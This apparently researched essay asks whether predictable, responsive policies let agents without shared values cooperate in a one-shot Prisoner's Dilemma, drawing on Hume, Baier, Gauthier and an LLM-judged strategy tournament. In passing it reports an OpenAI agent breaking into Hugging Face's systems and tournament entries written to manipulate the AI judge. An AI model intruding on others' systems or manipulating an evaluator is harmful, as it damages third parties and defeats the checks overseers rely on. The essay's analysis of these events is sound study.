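# Can predictable conduct support cooperation between agents that do not share values?

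## The problem and the claim

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its central problems is cooperation between agents that do not share values. Two agents share values when each cares about the outcomes the other cares about. Agents without shared values consider only their own payoffs, and can end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached. One proposed remedy is predictability. If each agent can tell from the other's rules what the other will do, they may be able to cooperate even though neither cares how the other fares. The proposal applies to people, firms and states, and lately to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user and increasingly deal with programs from other developers.

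### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing as defecting.

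The payoffs can be any numbers in the right order. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, uses 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives the row agent's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If it defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it is better by 1 on average however likely the other agent is to cooperate. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. An agent can see this from its own payoffs alone, without knowing what the other agent wants or whether it is rational.

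A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one if players may choose at random among their options, and he noted that no equilibrium can involve a dominated choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. From mutual cooperation, either agent can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. From mutual defection, an agent that changes alone drops from 1 to 0. So two agents that each choose well by their own values get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

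The payoffs can represent unselfish goals. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds that must each decide how to spend the last of their money. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and has no interest in the other town's streets. If both clean streets, each gets 3 units per dollar. If both fight warming, each gets 4, because each also values the other's spending. If only one fights warming, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. Subtracting 2 from each of these payoffs gives the ones in the table.

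### Unshared values and opposed interests

The two funds disagree about streets, but their interests are not directly opposed. Cooperation needs an outcome that each side prefers to what it would otherwise get. A zero-sum game between two players, such as chess, has no such outcome because one player's gain is always the other's loss, and no amount of mutual understanding could change that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs add up to 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, and both agents do better in the first case than in the last.

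Closer agreement in values does not remove the difficulty either. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 each for a tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Whatever level above 0 one agent chooses, the other does best by choosing one level lower, so the only equilibrium has both choosing 0 and getting 2. With more levels and the same bonus, the agents' aims can come arbitrarily close to perfect agreement, and the only equilibrium still produces the worst possible service.

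### The usual routes to cooperation

An agent that cares enough about the other faces no dilemma, because it will cooperate whatever the other does. In the game above, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and the other gains 2, so it cares enough if it values each unit of the other's payoff at more than half a unit of its own. Some AI models act as if they had such concern. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) put models from three developers in a simulated world where each had to earn credits to keep running, and let them trade their own credits against another model's. In the baseline setting, Claude Fable 5.1 valued the other's credits as highly as its own for nearly every counterpart. GPT Sol 5.6 did so only for a counterpart that the prompt described as its continuation, as a fork of itself or as having similar goals, and GLM 5.3 behaved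 much like Sol. The paper also reports that changing how the task is framed can alter the models' behaviour dramatically, so an agent cannot count on a stranger's agent to care about it.

Outside enforcement works on agents that care only about their own payoff. Nash called a game cooperative when players can talk and form coalitions that will be "enforced by an umpire". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an umpire who fines every defector more than 1 makes cooperation the dominant choice. Courts enforce contracts this way, and software can too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate their own terms before play starts. Then either a program enforces the deal, or a judge does so by interpreting the record of the conversation.

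That takes an authority with power over both sides that can detect a breach and find whoever is responsible. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities, so someone has to link an agent to a person or company before the law can be enforced. At the start of 2025 they found no system for dealings between agents comparable to the logins that identify human users. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) explain that the injured party sees what the agent did, while the company that hosts the model holds the account records, and neither can connect the two alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. No one knew whose agent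 it was until the two investigations were connected. Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can do such work case by case, but not at the speed and scale at which agents act. This kind of enforcement is too slow for a small deal that two agents settle in seconds.

Repetition needs neither concern nor an umpire. If two agents expect to meet again, each can make its later conduct depend on what the other did earlier. Consider permanent retaliation, also called the grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Against this rule, an agent that keeps cooperating expects

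2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 once, and at most 1 in each later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation holds if the agents expect at least one more round on average. With δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues use, steady cooperation is worth 10 and defection is worth 7.

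Tit-for-tat is a milder rule: cooperate first, then copy the other's previous move. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated game, but came only fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament under much the same conditions. With the payoffs above, it needs the same δ of at least 1/2 to sustain cooperation. An agent that defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 3 and 0 instead of 2 and 2, so it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two tit-for-tat players each have even a small chance of making a mistake, they fall into long runs of alternating defection, and in a long game their average payoff drops to that of random play, which is 1.5 here.

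All of this requires that the agents not know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each agent must also be able to recognise the other when they meet again. Reputation relaxes this requirement a little, because a new partner can punish an agent for defecting against an old one, but the record must still be attached to a name. Suppose that everyone treats newcomers as cooperators and that taking a new name reduces an agent's payoff by k. An agent that defects and then renames itself gets at least 3 − k per round, while a cooperator gets 2, so if k is below 1, the defector does better however many rounds remain. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a much fuller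 model of a market for AI services and also concludes that reputation alone may fail to keep an agent honest if it can cheaply abandon its identity and start again. Public registries of agents, such as the one set out in the proposed ERC-8004 standard for the Ethereum blockchain, record past conduct but do not by themselves make a new identity expensive.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, go further and argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents. An operator can swap the model, the instructions or the memory behind a name, so a good record may have been earned by what is in effect a different agent. This is a serious objection to trusting records. They also require that the agent feel pain at losing its good name. That condition seems stronger than necessary, because the derivation above works for any agent that picks the larger expected payoff, whether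 or not it feels anything.

### The claim

Suppose two agents from different developers meet once, briefly, over something too small to take to court. Neither has reason to think the other cares about its interests, nobody will enforce a promise, and they may never knowingly meet again. The dominance argument then applies in full. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models, when told to maximise their own points, nearly always defect in such single rounds.

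Prediction alone is not enough for agents that do not share values to cooperate. David Hume gave an early example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. "I have no kindness for you", one of them reasons, and he knows that the other has none for him. Whoever gets help today will have no reason to return it tomorrow. Both foresee this, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

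If the first farmer could see and rely on a rule by which the second helps those who have helped him, helping would save both harvests and refusing would lose both. The claim examined here extends this idea to agents that choose at the same time. Each agent chooses a policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might meet, including against each kind of counterpart. The claim is that two agents without shared values can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with no enforcer, if their policies meet four conditions.

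| Condition | What it requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Each policy cooperates with a policy that would cooperate with it and defects against one that would not | An agent switches to a defecting policy and the counterpart's choice stays the same |
| Observable | Each agent can learn enough of the other's actual policy before it acts | Defecting policies pass for cooperative ones often enough for the pretence to pay |
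| Stable | Each agent, when it chooses, follows the policy that the other observed, even if breaking it would pay | An agent shows one policy and then acts on another |
| Compatible | The two policies, though written separately, do cooperate when they meet | Two policies that cooperate with their own copies defect against each other, or never reach a decision |

If all four hold, each agent gets 2. An agent that switches to a defecting policy meets defection and gets 1. It can't get the 3 that made defection tempting, because that requires a counterpart that cooperates with a defector. Neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, even though defection still dominates if we consider only the two moves. An exact version of this result, known as program equilibrium, holds for programs that can read each other's code.

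The conditions are separate, and compatibility is easy to overlook. For example, two policies that each do whatever the other does are both responsive. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these policies, and the policies don't determine which one occurs.

It also matters how agents meet the conditions. If a policy is visible only because a common authority inspects it, or stable only because someone punishes a breach, then cooperation depends mainly on outside enforcement, and predictability adds little. The claim is only that such agents can cooperate, not that they will. Two policies of unconditional defection are also in equilibrium, since no policy earns more than 1 against a counterpart that always defects.

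## Why being predictable is not enough

An agent is predictable if an observer can use its rules or past conduct to forecast its choice better than chance. It is responsive if its choice depends on what the other agent would do. If an agent is perfectly predictable but not responsive, a self-interested counterpart has no reason to cooperate with it.

### Four agents

Consider four agents in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each meets a counterpart that knows its policy and cares only about its own payoff.

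| Agent | Predictable? | Responsive? | Counterpart gets by cooperating | Counterpart gets by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperates if the other would | Yes, to anyone who knows both policies | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | No | No | 1 on average | 2 on average |

The counterpart can forecast the unconditional cooperator's choice with certainty, and this only makes exploiting it safe. Defecting also pays against the unconditional defector and the coin-tosser. Only the conditional cooperator makes cooperation pay, because a counterpart that switches to defection loses the agent's cooperation. (When two such agents meet, each choice depends on the other, a circularity that needs its own solution.)

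The same comparison shows how responsive an agent must be. Let p be the chance that it cooperates with a cooperative policy, and q the chance that it cooperates with a defecting one. Cooperating costs the counterpart 1, and the agent's cooperation is worth 2 to it. So cooperating pays when

2(p − q) > 1, or p − q > 1/2.

For the unconditional agents and the coin-tosser, p and q are equal, so the difference is 0. An agent that cooperates with 90% of cooperators and 20% of defectors passes easily, even though nobody can forecast its choices perfectly. Any agent that passes must have p above 1/2 and q below 1/2, so an observer who knows the counterpart's policy can forecast the agent's choice better than chance. An agent responsive enough to pass is therefore predictable to some degree, but the unconditional agents are perfectly predictable and not responsive at all.

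Both agents need to be responsive. If a conditional cooperator meets an unconditional one, both cooperate and get 2. But the conditional cooperator could defect and get 3, so the pair is not in equilibrium. The unconditional cooperator gets 2 only as long as the other agent passes up that gain.

### Reliance without kindness

Hume's two farmers lost their harvests even though each predicted the other correctly. Hume thinks nobody can change the basic human passions, but in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he explains how such people can still learn to cooperate. One farmer helps the other "without bearing him any real kindness" because he foresees that the other will return the service to keep the exchange going. The other returns it because he foresees what he would lose by refusing. Both farmers are still selfish, but the second farmer's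 help is now a response to the first's.

Hume's solution depends on later dealings, because someone who breaks a promise, he writes, faces the penalty of never being trusted again. His example therefore shows that people can cooperate without kindness when they expect to deal with each other again. He also argues that without conventions, people could not make binding engagements "even tho' they could perceive each other's thoughts by intuition". They might see that someone had resolved to help, but in his view a resolution alone does not oblige anyone to act.

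Philosophers distinguish relying on someone's predictable behaviour from trusting them. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as reliance on another's good will. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his habits for their sake. Shoppers who no longer trust each other not to poison the food can still rely on each other's fear of the security guards.

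Kant's neighbours relied on his predictable walk, which he would have taken whatever they did. Hume's farmer relies on conduct that responds to his own but does not come from good will. The claim that agents can cooperate without shared values depends on this second kind of reliance, not on trust in Baier's sense.

Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, uses "trust" more widely. On his account, which he calls encapsulated interest, I trust you if you value our continuing relationship enough to count my interests among your own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry objects that this may describe only reliability. An employer could treat women well just to keep them around for his sexual fantasies, and few people would call him trustworthy. The entry also reports the objection to Baier's account that we often trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that they feel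 good will towards us.

The dispute matters little when agents meet only once, because Hardin's kind of trust is not available then either. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, illustrates this with an experiment called the Trust Game. An investor with £100 may hand over any part of it, the experimenter multiplies that part by, say, four, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. If the investor hands over everything and the trustee splits the £400, both do well. If more rounds will follow, the trustee has a reason to return something. In a single round, the trustee's interests do not include the investor's, so a self-interested trustee keeps everything.

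Faulkner adds that people mostly do cooperate in single rounds, even with strangers. But people have many motives that could explain this, such as wanting others to think well of them, and an agent built by another developer may have none of these motives.

Trust in Baier's sense may also not apply to machines at all. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) draws on her work to argue that a robot can disappoint its user but cannot, strictly speaking, betray anyone. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) define honest acts as ones that give others reasons for trust. Because they tie honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, they conclude that honesty applies only to AI systems that are appropriate to treat as persons. If they are right, dealings between most current agents can involve only reliance.

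### Cases the rule does not cover

Someone who relies on a rule loses the other party's judgement in cases the rule doesn't cover. A reader of Baier's paper suggested that a parent who sends a child to post a letter in the box on the corner leaves nothing to the child's discretion. Baier replied that boxes are sometimes sealed, as happened in Washington on Inauguration Day for security. The parent then trusts the child to be sensible and bring the letter back, rather than leave it on the ledge or wander off to find another box. An agent that only follows the rule "put the letter in that box" has no instruction for this case, and if it doesn't care about the letter, it has no reason to look for a good solution.

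More detailed terms help only up to a point. Baier observes that a contract can provide only for contingencies someone has imagined. She never thought to make her plumber agree not to plant explosives in her basement, and she couldn't list the acceptable ways of clearing a drain without being a competent plumber herself. Following the terms exactly can also do harm, as when Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, demands the pound of flesh his bond allows. Baier says he broke no agreement but still could not be trusted with one, because a trustworthy person also judges when not to insist on the terms.

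These gaps matter more when they occur more often or when more is at stake in them. Suppose a conditional cooperator's rule leaves out a fraction f of encounters, and it defects in all of them. Its counterpart can't tell beforehand which encounters these are. With the usual payoffs, the counterpart gets 2(1 − f) on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better by cooperating as long as f is below 1/2. But if it loses 10 instead of getting 0 when it cooperates in an uncovered encounter, cooperating yields 2 − 12f on average, and f must be below 1/12.

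Baier advises that when you merely rely on another party, you should leave them almost no discretion, since they could use it to hide that they are working against you. Explicit terms make a breach easy to establish, whereas a trusted party can pass off abuse as an honest mistake. Reliance therefore works well for small, well-specified dealings but badly for open-ended ones.

One way to cover more cases is to write the rule in ordinary language and have someone interpret it. This brings back discretion, but the interpreter holds it instead of the other party.

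### Nine written strategies

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested rules of this sort. Each strategy is a short, publicly visible text on how to treat others. In each round, one strategy acts as dictator and either splits an endowment of 60 equally with the recipient or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's text implies for this recipient. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

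A strategy that receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so each further unit adds less to its score than the one before. A dictator who takes all 60 units scores ln 61, about 4.11, and the recipient scores 0. If the dictator shares, each receives 30 units and scores ln 31, about 3.43. Each pair plays two rounds, with each strategy as dictator once, and the total scores have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma: 7.54 for taking from a sharer, 6.87 each for mutual sharing, 4.11 each for mutual taking and 3.43 for sharing with a taker.

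A dictator who shares gives up 4.11 − 3.43 = 0.68, and the recipient gains 3.43. The ratio of the recipient's gain to the dictator's loss, which Glass calls the exchange rate, is about 5.07. A strategy still gains if it shares with five others for each additional one that it induces to share with it. The same ratio is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so Glass's game favors cooperation much more. For sharing to benefit the dictator, a recipient needs to be only about 20 percentage points more likely to share with sharers than with takers, compared with 50 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

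The table below condenses the model's 81 decisions. The count of shares received includes the strategy's copy.

| Strategy | Rule in brief | Takes from | Shares received, of 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | Selfish | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share only with cooperators that are not "overly generous" | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish | 7 | 59.0 |
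| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat an unconditional cooperator | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with reciprocators | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
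| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's choices depend in a non-trivial way on whom it meets | Generous, Selfish | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | Nobody | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | Everyone | 1 | 40.4 |

The two unconditional strategies are the easiest to predict, and they came last. Selfish kept more points by never sharing in its nine rounds as dictator, but only Generous shared with it. Generous shared all nine times and received five shares. *Round 26*, a published record from the tournament, shows the Intelligence strategy taking all 60 points from Generous. Any strategy that treats every player the same fails the Intelligence strategy's test, even if it always shares.

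One strategy weakly dominates another if it never scores less, whichever opponent the two face, and sometimes scores more. Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Selfish, and four strategies, including Mirror, weakly dominate Generous. But other strategies also weakly dominate four of the seven conditional ones: Conditional cooperator, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence. Glass therefore overstates the results in saying that conditionally cooperative strategies consistently dominate. Each of the four shares with at least one strategy that takes from it. The other three, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, never do this, and no strategy in the pool weakly dominates them. So it wasn't enough for a strategy to respond to something about its opponent, such as apparent kindness or sophistication. The successful ones also avoided sharing with opponents that would take from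 them.

These decisions did not depend much on the choice of judge. Glass had two newer models decide all 81 cases again. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, and at least two of the three models supported each decision in the table. The five disputed cases all involved borderline classifications, such as whether Anti-exploiter was too generous. Such errors badly hurt the strategy that a judge misclassifies, because losing a share sets it back five times as much as giving one.

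### When cooperators punish each other

With no defectors in the pool, an unconditional cooperator scores as well as a conditional one, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from multiplying. Each one adds 3.43 to what a future defector can earn. Glass's pool contains two opposite answers to this problem, which he calls second-order norms because they judge a strategy by how it treats third parties.

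Cooperation coalition punishes strategies that share with defectors, such as Generous, by taking from them. It also takes from strategies whose rules it classes as too lax, including Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, although neither shares with Selfish. Chivalry instead protects unconditional cooperators, by treating each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator. For example, Conditional cooperator gains 0.68 by taking from Generous but loses 3.43 when Chivalry takes from it in turn.

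When Cooperation coalition and Chivalry meet, each takes from the other. Chivalry takes because Cooperation coalition would take from an unconditional cooperator, and Cooperation coalition takes because Chivalry is generous to unconditional cooperators. Each scores 4.11 instead of 6.87. Although both texts are visible, both strategies are responsive, and each would share with a copy of itself, their incompatibility alone prevents cooperation.

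This conflict makes little difference to total payoffs. Glass also modelled a population in which strategies that score better become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. The rest ended with a mix of Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Selfish nearly disappeared from both final populations, and their total payoffs differed by only 0.3%.

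All of this depends on the scoring rule. If every unit of the endowment were worth the same, sharing would only move 30 units from the dictator to the recipient, so the exchange rate would be 1 and mutual sharing would be no better than mutual taking. With an exchange rate below 1, defection takes over in Glass's model.

The ranking also depends on which strategies are in the pool, and Glass chose only nine, totalling about 500 words. He points out that no strategy can be best against all possible opponents, because someone could always write an opponent that recognises it and treats it badly. The proportion of each strategy in the pool matters too. With one Chivalry and six copies of Generous, a strategy that took from all six would gain 4.06 and lose only 3.43. Even when a strategy is dominant within the pool, universal defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

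Glass also excluded some kinds of strategy. When he announced the game in *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* (2025), a commenter predicted that the winners would be texts written to manipulate the judge. Glass replied that he reviewed entries by hand and rejected clear attempts to do this. Since the judge carried out each text as written, no entrant could show one rule and follow another.

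## Gauthier's argument from visible dispositions

Glass's players could read each other's rules in full, but people have to guess them from what others say and do. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that partial visibility can be enough for cooperation. His larger aim was to defend morality as a rational constraint on pursuing self-interest, starting from agents who have no concern for each other.

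### A choice between dispositions

Gauthier's problem comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. A character called the Fool agrees that it is reasonable to make covenants, but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it pays. Hobbes answers that people who know of this attitude will not admit the Fool to their covenants, and that he loses more this way than he gains by cheating. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that Hobbes nevertheless did not trust people to act on this reasoning and wanted a sovereign to punish breaches. Gauthier thought they could manage without the sovereign. His argument has six steps:

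1. A straightforward maximiser makes whichever choice gives it the most, given what others do. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma it defects.
2. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint strategy, here mutual cooperation, if it expects the other agent to do the same. Otherwise it defects too.
3. An agent can compare the two dispositions by the payoff it would expect from having each, taking everyone else's dispositions as fixed.
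4. Other agents can tell, with some errors, which disposition an agent has. Gauthier calls such agents translucent, which is less than transparent but more than opaque.
5. If agents recognise each other well enough, and enough of them are constrained maximisers, constraint has the higher expected payoff.
6. If a disposition is the best one for an agent to have, it is rational to act on it, even when the particular act costs the agent something.

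A constrained maximiser is a conditional cooperator that cares only about its own payoff. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) gives a case that distinguishes it from an agent that cooperates only to protect future dealings. Both may play tit-for-tat in a repeated game with a known end, but only the constrained maximiser cooperates in the last round, if it expects its partner to be constrained too.

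The argument depends on dispositions being visible. If others treated an agent the same whatever its disposition, it would still do better by defecting. With full transparency, an agent that adopts constraint gains 1 with every constrained partner and loses nothing with the rest.

### The threshold

Translucent agents sometimes misjudge each other's dispositions, and Gauthier works out how often they can do so before constrained maximisation stops being the better disposition to have. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and is exploited. Dividing the usual payoffs by 3 gives 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being the lone cooperator.

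Everyone gets 1/3 unless someone cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when it cooperates with another and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits it, so it expects

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constraint pays when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, two of them must be more than 3 times as likely to cooperate as one is to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser. If a tenth are constrained maximisers, the ratio must exceed 11. Even in a population with almost no straightforward maximisers, it must exceed 2.

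Suppose that p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a ratio of 6. Constraint is then better only if more than a fifth of the population is constrained. On the original scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, when half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), a constrained maximiser expects 1.25 and a straightforward one 1.10. When a tenth is constrained (r = 1/10), they expect 0.97 and 1.02. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden therefore reads Gauthier as showing only that constraint is better under these two conditions. Gauthier accepted that it would not be advantageous "in a world of Fooles".

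Gauthier leaves out one kind of error, in which two constrained maximisers meet but only one recognises the other. The one that recognises its partner cooperates, and the partner defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added this accidental exploitation to the model and examined which values p and q can take.

With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each constrained maximiser cooperates with another with probability p, whether or not the other also cooperates, each expects 1 + 2p − p = 1 + p from their meeting. The corrected threshold therefore keeps its form, but p now stands for the chance that a given one of them cooperates, not the chance that both do. If each independently recognises the other 80% of the time, Gauthier's p is 0.64 and the corrected one is 0.8. The correction favours constraint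 here because a one-sided mistake lowers the victim's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If a lone cooperator got −4 instead of 0, the victim would lose 5, and the correction would count against constraint.

### Whether others can see the disposition

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the assumption of translucency. He doubts that people can bind themselves to a disposition in advance, or that others could reliably tell if they had. Parfit notes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it would be best to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. In the example above, with half the population constrained, a disguise is worthwhile once it raises q above 0.2.

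Gauthier expected constrained maximisers to become better at spotting cheats. Uzan-Milofsky objects that he assumes this skill without explaining how it develops. Cheats also have good reason to improve their disguises. Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other, and suggested that being able to promise sincerely is worth more than the chances to cheat that it rules out. Parfit asks what sincerity adds for someone who could get away with insincerity, and thinks the argument needs the claim that Gauthier gave up.

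Accurate recognition may not be enough either. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, argues that the players must also have common knowledge of how well each of them detects dispositions. An agent that perfectly recognises its partner's disposition still has to know whether the partner recognises the agent's.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people cooperate without reading each other's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Orbell and Dawes on a Prisoner's Dilemma that players may decline to play. Having this option helped people who intended to cooperate, and in some conditions they did better than those who intended to defect. They expected others to cooperate because they were inclined to cooperate themselves, not because they had discerned anything about the other player. Their advantage came from being more willing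 to play, so it isn't available to an agent that has to play.

These doubts limit where Gauthier's argument applies, but it still holds for any agents whose policies others can inspect well enough. Binmore also objects that rational cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma contradicts game theory, but this objection is weaker. Sugden replies that payoffs can represent what a person would choose when deciding alone, without determining by definition what that person does in a game.

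### Two conditional dispositions

Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other perfectly. Each will cooperate if it expects the other to. Holly Smith pointed out in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991) that mutual defection is as consistent with this rule as mutual cooperation, so the rule does not settle what they do. Gauthier's p is the chance that they recognise each other *and* cooperate, so perfect recognition alone does not make p high.

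Sugden describes a simpler version of this difficulty. Two footballers on the same team must choose a direction at the same moment, one to pass and the other to run. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both go right, they have an 11% chance. If they choose different directions, they have no chance. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player replies that going right is good for him only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has given his teammate no more reason to do so than he has given him. By this reasoning, neither player gets a decisive reason to go right, even though they want the same thing.

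In a 1975 paper, Gauthier tried to solve such problems by adding the principle that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, each player should do its part in it. Sugden objects that an individual maximiser has reason to follow this principle only if it expects the other player to follow it. He thinks Gauthier had a better answer in constrained maximisation itself. The coach tells the players what they should do together, and a constrained maximiser already thinks in these terms, because it looks for the joint strategy that the two players would have agreed on and does its part.

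This answers Smith's objection if both agents reason this way and each knows that the other does. It therefore requires a shared way of reasoning, but not shared values. Agents that can inspect each other's rules exactly, such as programs that read each other's code, can instead resolve the circularity formally.

### Choosing when others also choose

In Gauthier's argument, an agent picks a disposition while everyone else's stays fixed. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what follows if the agent thinks some of the others' dispositions depend on its own. Franssen argues that Gauthier's argument covers only a single newcomer who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational agents must each choose a disposition, he finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

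The difference appears when both agents choose a disposition at the same time. If p is 0.6 (in the corrected sense) and q is 0.1, they expect the following payoffs.

| | Column is constrained | Column is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Row is constrained | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| Row is straightforward | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is now an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each agent is willing to cooperate given enough assurance that the other will. Constraint is better by 0.4 if the other agent is constrained and worse by 0.1 if the other is straightforward. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to be constrained, and also for both to be straightforward. Each should choose constraint only if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do so. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier later decided that the Prisoner's Dilemma had been the wrong starting point and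 that a theory of rational cooperation must solve an assurance game.

Mutual constraint is therefore still an equilibrium despite Franssen's objection. Gauthier's argument explains why an agent among constrained maximisers would stay constrained, but not how a group of straightforward maximisers would become constrained.

### Dilemmas where constraint falls short

Sobel also tests the claim that constrained maximisers will shut out straightforward ones. In his three-person dilemma, Row and Column are constrained maximisers and Level is a straightforward one. Row and Column cooperate, Level defects, and Row gets 3. If Row defected as well, Column would get 1 by cooperating alone and 2 by defecting, so Column would also defect and Row would get 2. Row therefore does better by staying constrained, even though Level benefits from the others' cooperation without cooperating. In *Must Constrained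 Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* (1996), Sobel adds that Gauthier's definition does not require constrained maximisers to exclude anyone.

Cooperators sometimes can't exclude a defector even if they want to. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of cheating can't take steroids against that rival and stay clean against the others. Two agents meeting alone don't have this problem, because each can exclude the other by refusing to cooperate.

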